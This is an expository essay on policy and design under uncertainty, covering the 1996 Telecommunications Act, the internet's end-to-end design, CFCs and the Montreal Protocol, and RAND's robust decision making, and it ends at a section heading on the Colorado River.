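In 2015 the FCC made heavy use of forbearance, its power to waive rules. Common-carrier law would have allowed the FCC to control broadband prices and make companies share their lines, but the agency applied the rules it wanted and waived most of the others. TechFreedom objected that the FCC was in effect writing a new Act and could later restore whatever it had waived. The second complaint seems right. Forbearance made an ill-fitting category less harmful, but companies could not be sure how long the relief would last.

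### Which clauses aged well

Universal service is the policy of making communications affordable to everyone. In a single section of the Act, Congress left one half of this policy open to revision and tied the other half to an existing industry, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches.

Congress defined universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" and told the FCC to update it as technology advanced. The FCC began with landlines and later added mobile phones and broadband. It also used the clause on classrooms to create E-Rate, which helps schools and libraries pay for internet access and was initially capped at about $2.25 billion a year. According to Hundt, more than 90% of classrooms were online within a few years.

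The money, however, comes mainly from a levy on companies that sell telecommunications services between states, which in 1996 largely meant long-distance calls. As revenue from those calls fell, the levy rose from 5.7% in the second quarter of 2000 to 31.8% in the third quarter of 2021. The Act's wording was only part of the reason, because Congress had also let the FCC charge some other companies. The FCC extended the levy to internet telephone services in 2006, but chose not to charge broadband in 2015, when it was briefly classified as a telecommunications service.

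The checklist for the Bells was even less flexible. Congress forbade the FCC to "limit or extend" its terms, and barred the agency from using forbearance on the checklist until the Bells had fully carried it out. The Bells would have lobbied the FCC to weaken any condition it could change, so Congress had reason to be strict. But the fixed terms also described the telephone network as it was in 1996.

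Congress was more cautious with another rule for the Bells, which required them to run their long-distance business as a separate company. The requirement would end three years after they received permission to enter the market unless the FCC extended it. An expiry date suits a rule about a fast-changing industry because officials have to justify keeping the rule rather than removing it.

Clauses tied to a type of network or company have aged worst. Clauses tied to a function have done better, but only when companies kept that function separate from others. Section 230 still applies fairly clearly to a website that displays its users' posts. The definition of a telecommunications service didn't depend on a particular technology either, but it led to more than twenty years of litigation because broadband companies sold two functions as one product. The FCC's powers to revise worked best when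 Congress gave it a goal, as it did with universal service. In the broadband dispute, the FCC could choose between two categories, but Congress had given it no clear test for choosing.

The anniversary assessments agree that technology quickly overtook the Act's categories, but draw different lessons. Hundt wants Congress to create an Artificial Intelligence Commission, with expert staff, to deal with issues such as children's safety, lost jobs and power for data centres. The FCC already existed when the internet arrived, and Hundt sees no comparable body for AI. Mark Jamison, of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, replies that such an agency would write rules that freeze a fast-changing industry. The R Street Institute blames Congress for keeping separate rules for each industry and for giving the FCC powers that were too open-ended.

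The Act's history gives each side some support. The FCC's attempt to design competition in local calls illustrates Jamison's fears, but its protection of early internet providers shows that an agency can help a new industry that depends on an old monopoly. It is hard to say how much either mattered overall. As the economist John Mayo points out in Jamison's volume, the Act came into force just as mobile phones and the internet were spreading, so better and cheaper services are weak evidence that any particular clause worked.

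Congress has not replaced the Act. Changing it would probably require another bargain among powerful industries, which now include the large internet companies. At a House hearing in March 2026, members of both parties agreed that the law was outdated, and committee staff asked whether technology-neutral rules should replace the separate rules for each industry. Neutral wording would remove some of the old boundaries, but the long dispute over broadband concerned two definitions that were already technology-neutral.

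## How the internet was designed for uses nobody had thought of

After 1996, companies could start new internet services without permission from the network's owners. Engineers had made this possible in the 1970s and 1980s, when people used computer networks mainly to log in to distant machines, transfer files and send email.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, initially wanted the internet to let people on an experimental radio network use the large computers on an older network, the ARPANET. David Clark, who took charge of the design in 1981, recalls in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988) that the engineers expected to connect other kinds of network later, although local networks had not yet emerged.

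The internet carries data in packets, small blocks that each include the address of the destination computer. Machines called routers pass each packet towards that address without any guarantees, so packets can go missing, arrive twice or arrive out of order. As Clark explains in *Designs for an Internet* (2017), people writing a new application need to know only about this basic service, not whether the packets travel by radio or optical fibre. Likewise, people inventing a new kind of link need to make it carry packets, but don't need to know what the packets are for.

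### Putting the work at the edges

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explained why a network that loses data can be a good foundation. Its end-to-end argument is that some functions can be performed completely and correctly only by the applications at the two ends of a connection. Building such a function into the network may make the applications faster, but they still have to perform it themselves.

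Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The network might damage a packet, but A's disk might misread the file, a program might miscopy it, or either computer might crash. A perfect network would prevent only the damage in transit. It is safer for B to save the file, read it back from the disk and calculate a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does. If B's checksum differs from A's, A sends the file again. This check catches errors from every source, and a careful program needs it however good the network is.

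Programmers at MIT learned this when a faulty machine in their network damaged part of an operating system's source code. The network checked packets on each link, so they had assumed that their files were safe. But the machine, which joined some of the links, was swapping two bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data internally, where nothing checked for errors. The owners had to correct the files by comparing them with old listings.

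Saltzer and colleagues did not regard their argument as an absolute rule. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives whole 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets arrives whole about once in 23,000 attempts. Catching some losses before the final check therefore saves a lot of time. Engineers can decide whether to do so based on speed alone, because the final check ensures that the copy is correct either way.

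Too much reliability can also do harm. Two people talking over a network would rather miss a fraction of a second of speech than wait while the network resends a lost packet and holds up the rest. If one misses a word, they can ask the other to repeat it.

The internet's designers had met this problem. They first hoped that a single protocol, or set of rules for exchanging data, would suit every use. But it did not suit live speech, or a tool for finding faults in distant computers, which has to work with whatever data gets through when a machine is failing. So they split the protocol in two. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries packets and does little else. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at each end and adds reliable delivery for applications that need it.

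The engineers did this without having to imagine social networks or online shops. When they found two uses that their design did not fit, they removed an assumption from the network instead of adding a feature for each use.

### Telephones and Minitel

Telephone companies built their networks around one known use, conversation, and ran most services from their own exchanges. In *The Real Options Approach to Standards for Building Networkbased Services*, Gaynor, Bradner and colleagues compare two ways to show a caller's identity on an internet telephone. Only the provider can change how the service works if its central equipment runs it, whereas two users can try a new version between themselves if their telephones do. Gaynor and colleagues think Tim Berners-Lee probably could not have created the Web if he had needed a network authority's permission to experiment.

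Even the telephone network allowed experiments at its edges, where businesses could install their own small exchanges. Manufacturers tried out thousands of features on these exchanges. Telephone companies later copied successful ones, including voicemail and speed dialling, as Gaynor and Bradner report in *A Real Options Framework to Value Network, Protocol, and Service Architecture* (2005).

France's Minitel, a national online system that was spreading by 1983, was even more open. Users dialled a local gateway from home to reach services that private companies had developed. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* calls it "a public platform for private innovation", though Silicon Valley veterans tend to remember it as a warning against government-run online systems. It grew to more than 20,000 services before the Web took off. According to History of Information's *The Minitel*, 25 million people were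 using it at the end of 1999, and France Télécom did not close it until 2012.

A company could therefore offer Minitel users a service that nobody had planned for, as long as a distant computer could send it as pages to a simple screen, because the basic terminal could not run new programs. Internet users could install any software they liked, so they could also try new kinds of service.

### Why many trials are worth more than one

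Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark (not the internet engineer) developed a theory that helps explain why this freedom is valuable. They studied modular computers, in which designers can change one part without redesigning the others. Several teams can each try a new version of a part, and the maker can keep the best. According to *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002), the value of this option depends on how widely the results vary, what each experiment costs, and how "visible" the part is, meaning how much changing it affects the others.

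Suppose the payoff from each trial follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so about two-thirds of payoffs fall between −σ and +σ. A single trial is worth nothing on average, but people who make two trials and keep the better one can expect to gain 0.56σ. This is because the better payoff equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average has an expected value of zero, and the gap has an expected value of 1.13σ.

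For n trials with a mean payoff of V, the expected value of the best is:

V + Q(n) × σ

Q(n) is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of n trials exceeds the mean. The table shows Q(n) for independent trials, and what remains after subtracting a tenth of a standard deviation for each trial.

| Number of trials | Expected best, Q(n) | After paying for every trial |
|---|---|---|
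| 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −7.49 |

Extra trials always raise the expected best outcome, but each adds less than the one before. More variation also helps, because doubling σ doubles the gain from any number of trials. Both results assume that people can drop the failures. The middle column also assumes that failures cost nothing. If each trial has even a modest cost, five trials are worth more than ten, and 100 produce a large net loss.

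Gaynor and Bradner apply this to networks. Central control often makes a service cheaper to run, and they call this saving the business and technical advantage of central control. An open network is worth more if Q(n) × σ is greater than the saving. If σ is $10 million and central control saves $12 million, five independent trials are worth $11.6 million, which is not quite enough to justify openness, but ten are worth $15.4 million.

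The formula subtracts only the cost of the winning service. This suits a network owner, who does not pay for other people's failed experiments, but it understates the cost of openness to society as a whole.

The formula also implies that central control becomes more attractive as people learn what they want, because σ shrinks. Gaynor and Bradner support this with the growth of centrally run email services such as Hotmail after email programs had settled on much the same features. This is weak evidence, because Hotmail also let people read their messages from any computer, which might have won it customers even if nobody had learned anything about what makes a good email service.

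The theory only partly covers concepts that do not yet exist. Gaynor and colleagues define the trials as different ways to provide the same service, such as email, and someone has to estimate how widely the payoffs will vary, which nobody in 1980 could have done for the Web. But a network's owners can benefit from a new idea without estimating its value, as long as they don't block the person who has it. Gaynor and Bradner also suspect that extreme payoffs, both good and bad, are more common than a normal distribution predicts. If so, the best of many trials may be worth far more than the table shows, and the worst may do far more harm.

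### What the designers ranked last

In 1988 Clark listed the designers' goals in order of importance, below the main aim of connecting existing networks:

1. Communication continues when networks or routers fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Connecting a computer takes little effort.
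7. The resources that people use are accountable.

Clark used "accountability" to mean keeping track of who uses how much of the network. It came last on the list because an army at war cares more about using whatever equipment still works. Clark wrote that a mainly commercial network would put it at the top.

The list does not mention security. In a 2013 commentary on the paper, Clark found it "somewhat odd" that the word had not come up. The designers had put survival first because a military network might face a hostile environment, but they had no good answer to an enemy who connected to the network and sent packets like any other user.

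The way the internet's designers protected it against failures made misbehaving computers harder to deal with. They stored all the essential information about a connection in the computers at its ends, so that a router could break down without losing any of it. As a result, routers handle each packet separately and cannot directly see which packets belong together. This makes it hard to work out what each user owes or to tell whether a computer is behaving properly. Clark acknowledges in his commentary that the design relies on trusting the computers at the edges and that it offers few ways to discipline one that misbehaves.

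These choices led fairly directly to attacks that overwhelm a computer with traffic, because the network tries to deliver packets whether or not the recipient wants them. They also left the internet with only weak ways to identify who sent something, because a packet's address refers to a computer rather than the person using it, and the designers had not settled who or what should count as an accountable party.

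The ranking explains spam less well. Better accounts of network use would show that a computer had sent a lot of data, but not that nobody wanted it. Telephone companies kept detailed accounts for billing, and people still received nuisance calls. Spam has more to do with leaving decisions to the ends of the network, since recipients can reject a message only after they have spent time and sometimes money receiving it.

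The designers could have known about some of these dangers. Saltzer and colleagues discussed encryption, which had been a public topic in computer networking since at least 1973, and considered users who might deliberately leak secrets. Clark reported in his 1988 paper that badly written software on some computers had occasionally caused serious trouble for the whole network. The designers seem to have lacked the concept of a network of strangers, in which ordinary users might be the main source of harm. Clark writes in his commentary that they anticipated misbehaving computers but had "no view as to how to think about it".

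The internet's designers also made at least one choice that was very hard to undo. In the mid-1970s someone proposed variable-length addresses, which would have left more room for growth. The designers chose a fixed length because routers of the time could not easily read variable-length addresses fast enough. Addresses later ran short, and many organisations installed devices that rewrite the addresses in passing packets. Gaynor and Bradner complain that these devices break many applications, including most systems for internet telephone calls. People could change almost anything at the edges of the network only because everyone had agreed on the same basic packet, and that agreement was a form of lock-in.

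### Rethinking the argument

By 2001 spam and attacks were common. In *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, Blumenthal and Clark observed that the examples in the 1984 paper assume the computers at both ends cooperate willingly. They thought the loss of trust between users might be the most fundamental change in the internet, and warned that the original approach had no "guard rails to keep users on the road".

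Organisations were already responding to abuse with guard rails of their own, which brought back the need for permission. A firewall inspects traffic and typically blocks anything not on a list of approved uses. Gaynor and Bradner point out that it therefore blocks every new application, however harmless, until somebody approves it.

Blumenthal and Clark did not want to abandon the end-to-end argument. They worried that controls inside the network would block new applications, and asked what the internet would look like if inventors had needed a licence for each new application. They often preferred remedies outside the network's core, including legal ones. For example, a government can regulate a bank more easily than it can regulate all its customers. An imperfect control at the network's edge may also be good enough.

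Ten years later, Clark and Blumenthal's *The end-to-end argument and application design* reinterpreted the argument around trust. In their view, a function belongs wherever users can trust someone to perform it properly, which may be an email company's server rather than their own computer. Around 2008, Clark had already put security first in a list of requirements for a future internet.

### When openness is a good bargain

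A network that allows unforeseen uses also allows harmful ones, because nobody can write a rule that admits only the good uses before knowing what they are. The theory of trials helps show when this risk is worth accepting.

The best of ten trials from a normal distribution has an expected payoff of 1.54σ, and because the distribution is symmetrical, the worst has an expected payoff of −1.54σ. People who can keep the best and drop the rest gain 1.54σ on average. If they keep the best but cannot get rid of the worst, they gain nothing on average, no matter how many trials they allow. If they can prevent half the harm from the worst, they gain 0.77σ.

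The theory in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* applies only if people can rank the results afterwards. This can be difficult, as with spam. Recipients would end it, but the senders decide whether to continue, and they rank it by what they earn.

Openness is therefore most attractive when good uses are hard to predict, failed uses mainly hurt the people who try them, and others can stop a harmful use before it spreads too far. It is a poor choice when one failure could be catastrophic or permanent. Openness suited the early internet because the network had few users, most of whom trusted one another. The case for it weakened as banks, hospitals and governments came to depend on the same network, but the Web and much else that people built there probably still justify it.

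The designers could have made a better trade-off without knowing which abuses would come. Clark's commentary explains that the internet recovers from faults so well that people often notice only that it has become slow. The designers never required computers to report when they were recovering from an error, or decided who should receive such reports.

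## CFCs and how to weigh harms that have no name yet

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that American chemists introduced around 1930 to make refrigerators safer. They passed every safety test anyone thought to apply. More than forty years later, chemists worked out that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

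### A refrigerant that passed its tests

Many early household refrigerators ran on methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, which cooled well but could poison people if they leaked. Frigidaire, the refrigerator division of General Motors, asked the chemist Thomas Midgley to find a replacement. In his radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime*, Kettering, General Motors' head of research, said the new gas had to be non-flammable, non-toxic, non-irritating and inexpensive.

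According to the reference publisher EBSCO, an error in a reference work apparently led Midgley's colleagues to consider fluorine compounds. Invention & Technology reports that Midgley and Albert Henne made a series of them and tested each one's boiling point, flammability, toxicity and other physical properties. The best was dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon 12. According to Salem Press, Midgley had several bottles of one ingredient and happened to start with the only pure one, which produced a gas that did not harm the test animals. The other bottles would also have produced toxic gases, which might have discouraged the team from using fluorine at all.

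At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley breathed in the vapour and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable. General Motors and the chemical company Du Pont set up a joint company, which began production in December. The US Bureau of Mines published a study of the gas's toxicity the same year, and in 1933 Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests products for safety, compared the fire, explosion and health hazards of common refrigerants.

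All these tests concerned people near a leaking machine, and the testers did not ask what would happen to the gas after it drifted outside.

### Where the gas went

By the early 1970s manufacturers were also using CFCs in aerosol cans and plastic foam. The British scientist James Lovelock found traces of a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, and wrote in 1973 that he could conceive of no hazard from it. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, wondered what eventually destroyed the gas. In 1974 they argued that nothing near the ground did, so it would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break it apart and release chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) can then take part in two reactions:

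Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O<sub>3</sub>). The second frees the chlorine atom to do it again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Molina and Rowland's theory had led chemists to expect a slow thinning, mostly at higher altitudes. The severe loss over Antarctica came from reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which the theory had left out. Molina and Rowland had identified the hazard, but they did not have the concept needed to explain this loss.

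Scientists in 1930 knew that the ozone layer existed, but not that traces of chlorine could destroy it. They could still have asked where gases as stable as CFCs would end up. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them reach the stratosphere, and it made the mistake slow to undo, because Freon 12 lasts about a century in the atmosphere.

### An entry for "something else"

A planner can allow for such a harm by adding a catch-all to her list of outcomes, a single entry for "something we have not thought of". Suppose an engineer in 1930 values CFCs at 10 if nothing unforeseen happens and the old refrigerant at 6, in arbitrary units. She gives a probability of 0.1 to an unnamed outcome of using CFCs, with value x. To get the expected value of CFCs, she multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results:

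0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × x = 9 + 0.1x

This is less than 6 only if x is below −30. She should therefore choose CFCs unless she thinks the unnamed outcome would be worse than that. The threshold depends heavily on the probability, p. In general it is 10 − 4/p:

| Probability of the unnamed outcome | The old refrigerant is better if that outcome is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −390 |
| 0.05 | −70 |
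| 0.1 | −30 |
| 0.2 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

The calculation assumes that the old refrigerant has no chance of causing an unforeseen harm. If it had the same chance of an equally bad one, the two catch-alls would cancel out and CFCs would be 3.6 units better whatever the value of x. A catch-all affects the choice only if unforeseen harms are more likely or worse for one option than for the other. The engineer had some reason to think this was true of CFCs, because they were almost entirely new to the atmosphere, whereas volcanoes have always released sulphur dioxide.

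Steele and Stefánsson accept the catch-all only in a modest form. They doubt that anyone can make sense of an entry for every possibility she has overlooked, because she would need some grasp of all the possibilities to know what was left over. But she can have an entry for a broad class of surprises that she suspects she has missed. In their example, someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work allows for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies. They also think it is wrong to attribute a catch-all to people who never suspect that they are missing anything, and Midgley's team may not have suspected that they were.

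A person's choice can reveal the value she puts on her catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a policymaker who rejects solar radiation management, a proposed technique for cooling the planet, even though she would favour it under every outcome she can list. She must think the unlisted outcomes are very bad. If the engineer used a probability of 0.1 and still refused CFCs, she would be valuing the unnamed outcome at less than −30. Her colleagues could argue with her about that number, though the method cannot show whether it is sensible. The method also fails if she suspects that every outcome on her list has some unknown side effect, because she then has no fully described outcomes to compare with the others.

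### When the harm gets a name

Once someone identifies the unnamed outcome, the planner has to fit it in among the others. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a theory of how to do this. In their approach, the outcomes she already knew about keep their relative odds. If P is her probability before the discovery and P⁺ her probability afterwards, then for any two old outcomes A and B:

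P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose a chemist in 1973 thinks there is a 0.8 probability that CFCs stay in the air indefinitely and a 0.2 probability that the sea or soil absorbs them. She then hears that sunlight might break them up in the stratosphere, and gives this a probability of 0.5. The older possibilities share the remaining 0.5 in the same four-to-one ratio, so they fall to 0.4 and 0.1. Keeping that ratio seems reasonable, because the new idea is not evidence about whether the sea or soil absorbs CFCs. But this rule does not determine the 0.5 she gave the new idea, so she has to get that number some other way.

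Steele and Stefánsson object that a new idea can change the relative odds of old ones. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He gives a probability of 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to a warm friendship. Someone then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for him, and he gives this a probability of 0.5. If they are planning a party, they are presumably just friends, so the whole 0.5 counts towards friendship. Friendship now has a probability of 0.6 and an affair 0.4, whereas reverse Bayesianism would keep an affair four times as likely as friendship.

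A defender might answer that the party should be a separate, third outcome, but an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani shows that adding an outcome does not always help. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and an onlooker believes the tails side always shows a lion. She gives heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. She then learns that a few of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead, and gives the toss landing on Stonehenge a probability of, say, 0.05. If heads and the lion had to stay equally likely, each would fall to 0.475. But the coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and only the lion should fall, to 0.45.

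Another possible defence splits the change into two steps. The man first becomes aware of the party and keeps his old odds, and then learns something that shifts them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the two steps that he could learn from. They accept that the rule may hold within Karni and Vierø's more restricted model, and in ordinary cases where the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison. For example, a tenant who realises that her landlord might sell her flat has no reason to change her mind about whether the new neighbours will be noisy. But they doubt that any general rule can specify which beliefs a new idea should leave unchanged.

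In 1973 a regulator might have put the odds at four to one that a very stable gas was safer than one that broke down within weeks. After reading Molina and Rowland's theory of ozone depletion, she should have revised those odds, because the theory made stability a reason for concern.

### What past surprises can teach

Reverse Bayesianism is useful only after somebody has had the new idea. In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, the economists Grant and Quiggin (2012) consider what people can do beforehand. They show that in standard formal models nobody can believe that there are possibilities they are unaware of, but people can still infer from experience that such possibilities exist. Everyone has overlooked things in the past and seen other people do the same, so they can reasonably conclude that they are overlooking something now.

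Grant and Quiggin do not estimate the value of the next surprise from the average of past ones, because they think reasoning from past surprises provides no well-defined probabilities. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), they instead use this reasoning to justify simple rules such as the precautionary principle. This is roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harm even before science has fully established cause and effect. The strong form they consider rules out any plan open to unfavourable surprises if a secure alternative exists. Their modified form allows such a plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss.

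Their example is a project that may have a hidden hazard, which a study would reveal. Suppose the project gains 3 if there is no hidden hazard and loses 6 on average if there is one, and that the study costs 1:

| Rule | No hidden hazard | Hidden hazard | Average if 4 projects in 10 have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 3 | −6 | −0.6 |
| Refuse (strong form) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study first, and refuse if a hazard appears (modified form) | 2 | −1 | 0.8 |

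A planner who has not thought of the hazard sees only the first column of numbers, in which the study loses 1. Her only reason to do the study is that similar projects have surprised her before. With these numbers, studying first is the best rule if between one-sixth and two-thirds of projects have a hidden hazard. Below that range she should approve without a study, and above it she should refuse. An outsider who knew about all the hazards could work out which range applies, but the planner has to judge it from experience.

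The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Grant and Quiggin avoid this problem by requiring a secure alternative, one whose possible results people already understand. The alternative need not be harmless, so sulphur dioxide might have qualified in 1930 even though leaks could poison people.

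CFCs show a weakness in the advice to study first. In Grant and Quiggin's example, the study always reveals the hazard if there is one. Midgley and others did study the new gases, but no study they could have designed in 1930 would have revealed the chemistry of ozone depletion. The advice to keep a fallback is more useful here, because a fallback can still help if people discover the hazard after production has started.

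Steele and Stefánsson are more willing to use numbers. They think a planner can give a catch-all a rough probability and value, as she does with any other vaguely described outcome. They also defend Awareness Reflection, the principle that her present confidence should roughly equal the average of the levels she expects to have once she is aware of more. Suppose she thinks new ideas are equally likely to leave her 90% or 30% confident that CFCs are safe. She should then be 60% confident today.

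This still leaves the question of what value to put on the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a policymaker might make it negative because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have tended to disrupt nature and society. But the answer depends on which surprises she counts. American factory owners who installed electric motors found savings that nobody had promised them, and Iceland's hydropower turned out to have a benefit that its builders knew nothing about. New industrial chemicals have a worse record. Even if everyone agreed on the right comparison, a few disasters could dominate the average, and a short record might not include any. The engineer in 1930 could have defended −10 or −1,000, and with a probability of 0.1 these lead to opposite choices. (The problem is harder still for effects centuries away.)

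Planners can sometimes limit the worst outcome without being able to estimate it. If the engineer knew that people would monitor the gas and could stop production in time to keep the outcome from falling below −20, CFCs would be worth at least 7 at a 0.1 probability of harm, compared with 6 for the old refrigerant. Nobody made such arrangements in 1930, and governments began to build them more than half a century later.

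### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to control substances that damage the ozone layer. The first version required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which would not have been enough to let the ozone layer recover. But the treaty included a procedure for tightening its limits.

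Governments must review the limits at least every four years, using advice from panels of experts on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Hundreds of scientists contribute to the scientific assessment, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. For the latest assessment, authors revised several drafts in response to reviews and could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026. They met in Geneva in July to settle the summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

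Governments can use an adjustment to set tighter limits or earlier deadlines for a substance already on the treaty's list. They try to agree unanimously, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough as long as it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. To add a new substance, governments need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

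Governments soon used these powers. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. This flexibility had option value because governments could accept a modest limit in 1987 and tighten it as the evidence improved. In the American dispute over broadband, by contrast, officials kept changing the rules without learning much.

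Adjustments are quick because they stay within the treaty's existing categories. Industry replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Because the treaty was about ozone, it had no limits on HFCs that could be adjusted, so governments had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

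Every country has ratified the original treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continued.

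Checking such forecasts takes decades of measurements because the weather changes the ozone hole from year to year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, peaking at 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the greater ozone loss to the weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

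The treaty exempts feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators had assumed only 0.5% of this material would escape. Continuing industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery, and research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) suggests that feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade. Governments knew about feedstocks from the start but underestimated their emissions.

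They can correct the exemption only if someone keeps measuring what escapes and how the ozone layer responds. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing.

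## Robust decision making and the Colorado River

A planner who cannot assign a convincing probability to a catch-all can still compare strategies across the futures she can list. Robust decision making is a method for doing this with a computer. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed it around 2000. One of its largest applications has been a study of the Colorado River that looked 50 years ahead.

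Robust decision making grew out of an argument about war games. In the early 1980s, RAND was building detailed computer simulations of combat. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and a British fleet sailed south. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers declined because they thought their simulations provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. Lempert and colleagues later answered that analysts can run an imperfect model thousands of times under different assumptions to learn when a plan would fail, even if they cannot say which assumptions are right.

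### How the method works

In conventional analysis, people first agree how likely each future is and then calculate which option is best. Robust decision making reverses the order. Analysts start with a proposed strategy and look for the futures in which it fails, so people who disagree about the future can still study the same results. They work in five steps:

1. **Frame the decision.** The people involved list the strategies open to them, the uncertain factors they cannot control, and the measures by which they will judge success. They also choose a model that links the three.
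2. **Run every strategy through many futures.** Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors, such as low rainfall with high demand.
3. **Find the conditions of failure.** A program searches the results for a short description of the futures in which a strategy misses its goals.
4. **Compare the strategies.** The analysts show what each one gains and gives up, for example in cost and reliability.
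5. **Revise and repeat.** People use the failures to design better strategies, add new futures and run the model again. In an example about flood walls in BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, early results might suggest a layout that nobody had considered.

The third step balances simplicity against accuracy. Suppose a water plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The description "average flow is low" might fit 250 runs, of which 175 are failures. It then covers 88% of the failures, but 30% of the runs it fits are successes. Adding "and there is a long drought" might narrow this to 180 runs, of which 162 are failures. The longer description misses 13 more failures but includes only 18 successes, down from 75.

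An early study by Robalino and Lempert, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe in *Tough enough?*, compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. The model simulated many energy users who chose between technologies and learned from one another. Its 30 uncertain inputs had too many combinations to run them all, so a search program selected 1,611 varied ones. With each of these, the model reproduced the main economic trends from 1950 to 2000, but its projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

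Robalino and Lempert found that a tax with a subsidy could work better than a tax alone if energy users had different preferences and if wider use made new technologies much cheaper or helped people learn about them. They mapped which policy a person should prefer given her own view of how likely these conditions were, without giving a likelihood themselves. Two people who disagreed about the probabilities could then see whether their disagreement affected the choice.

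### Regret, and what it leaves out

Lempert and colleagues often compare strategies by their regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves in a given future and what the best available strategy would have achieved there. The table shows what three strategies achieve in three futures, with regret in brackets.

| Strategy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (0) | 20 (40) | 10 (70) | 70 |
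| B | 70 (30) | 60 (0) | 50 (30) | 30 |
| C | 40 (60) | 50 (10) | 80 (0) | 60 |

A planner who wants to minimize her largest regret should choose B, although it is the best strategy in only one future.

Now suppose somebody thinks of a fourth future, in which A yields 0, B yields −100 and C yields 50. The regrets there are 50, 150 and 0. B's largest regret rises to 150, while A's is still 70 and C's is still 60, so the planner should choose C. B was robust only relative to the first three futures, and running thousands of variations on those three would not have revealed the problem.

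The result also depends on which strategies are on the list. Suppose a strategy D, which yields 150, 0 and 0, is added to the original three futures. The best possible result in the first future is now 150, so the largest regrets become 70 for A, 80 for B, 110 for C and 80 for D. The planner should now choose A over B because D was added, even though she does not choose D. Mogensen and Thorstad advise against using regret to define what counts as good enough.

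Analysts can avoid giving one extreme future so much influence by counting the futures in which a strategy's regret is acceptably small. If the limit is 40, B and C each pass in three of the four futures, and A passes in two. B and C tie even though B loses 100 in the future where it fails, so a planner who cares about disasters also needs to know how badly each strategy fails.

### The Colorado River Basin Study

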